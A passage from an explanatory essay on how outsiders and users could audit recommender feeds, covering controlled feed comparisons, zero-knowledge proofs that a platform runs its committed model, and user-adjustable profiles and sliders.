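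The result also depends on which feeds are compared. Two versions of a feed that both maximise viewing time could do equal harm, and a test between them would find no difference. Including a group with a time-ordered feed would help, although its members would still follow accounts that the old recommender had suggested, as they did on X. Friends also influence one another, so a feed can affect people outside its group, which makes the difference between groups smaller than the feed's full effect.

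This method can detect harm that nobody predicted, but it does not reveal the cause, so engineers would still need the formula or an inspection tool to work out what to change. The company runs the test and holds the data, so outsiders would have more reason to trust the results if it published its questions and planned analysis in advance and let independent researchers conduct the survey.

### Proof of which model ran

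Readers of X's code cannot tell whether X's servers run that code. Cryptography could let them check without making the model public. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's parameters. The string does not reveal the parameters, but the company cannot later claim that it came from a different model.

When the recommender scores a post, the company also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model gives this score for this user and this post. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so an auditor can check the proof without seeing the model or the user's history. The company could then no longer show auditors a better-behaved model than the one its users get.

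Producing such a proof takes far more computing than calculating the score, so proving every score for a large network would be impractical at present, but spot checks could be enough. Suppose a platform secretly uses another model for 1 per cent of its scores. If an auditor demands proofs for 300 scores chosen at random, her chance of picking at least one false score is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. For this to work, the platform would have to record all its scores before it learned which ones she had chosen.

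A company could pass every check with a harmful model. The proof also covers only the calculation it describes. If another program had wrongly labelled a post as spam, or the retrieval stage had never selected it, a proof about the ranking model would not reveal this. Still, each new model would need a new commitment, so outsiders would have a dated list of every update and would know when to repeat their tests.

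### What users can do themselves

Most of these methods help users only indirectly, because a user will not test thousands of predictions, train an autoencoder or check a cryptographic proof. She benefits if an auditor does so and publishes a finding she can act on, or if the company changes the feed because it expects to be caught.

A profile is different because the user can work with it directly. She can tell better than any auditor whether a description of her tastes is wrong. But she cannot easily tell whether correcting it changed her recommendations, for the same reason that she cannot tell whether a "Not interested" button works on a rare topic. An auditor could make the same edit to thousands of profiles and publish how much the recommendations changed.

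Sparse autoencoders could also give users something to adjust. Spišák and colleagues blended a user's list of active units with a single unit that she might want more of:

new list = (1 − α) × old list + α × chosen unit

With α at 0.15, increasing the "love story" unit for a fan of classic Hollywood films brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited their existing tastes. With Mult-VAE, increasing the unit that best represented a tag did not work at all. A platform would therefore have to test each slider before offering it.

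People seem to want controls of this sort. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a mock-up of TikTok with 19 people. It had sliders for five kinds of data, including search history and friends' activity. An icon on each video showed which kind had contributed most, and a diary linked the user's actions to later changes in the feed. Participants said these features helped them understand how their actions affected their feed. But the mock-up had no recommender behind it, so they could not find out whether a real feed would have responded to the sliders.

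A proof of execution could make one of those settings checkable. If a user set the search-history slider to zero, the platform could prove that the model had received no search data when it ranked her feed. Her phone could verify the proof automatically and warn her if the check failed. The proof would not show her why a video came first.
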